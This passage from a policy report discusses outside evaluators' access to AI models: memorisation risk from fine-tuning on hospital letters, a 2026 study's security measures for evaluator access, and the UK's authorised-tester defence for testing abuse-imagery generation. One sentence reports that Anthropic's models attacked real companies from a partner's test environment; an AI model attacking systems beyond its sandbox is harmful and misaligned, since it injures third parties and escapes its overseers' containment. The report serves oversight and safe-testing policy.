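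If the institute fine-tuned the model on the letters, the model might memorise them, and the hospital would then have to treat the new weights as a possible copy of its records. The institute should therefore use invented letters for any fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks. They suggest interfaces that keep the weights on the provider's servers, tests on the provider's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and confidentiality agreements. These measures are sensible against theft and leaks, but the study appeared in January 2026, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies from a partner's test environment. A confidentiality agreement would not have stopped those attacks. For a test like the hospital's, in which the model has no tools, AL2 through an interface or enclave adds little danger. A provider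 should be much more careful about giving an outside evaluator a hacking agent with few safeguards, and should first check that the evaluator's test environment is isolated.

### The UK's authorised-tester scheme

Some tests involve material that nobody may lawfully hold without special permission. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were legally blocked from testing whether AI could produce child sexual abuse imagery, or faced serious legal risk if they tried, because a successful test could be a crime. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise, covering this imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation,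 a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, as possible testers. Ministers can charge fees and set conditions, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The conditions could require an isolated test environment, though the Act itself does not. The defence will exist only once ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them, which does not appear to have happened by early December 2026.
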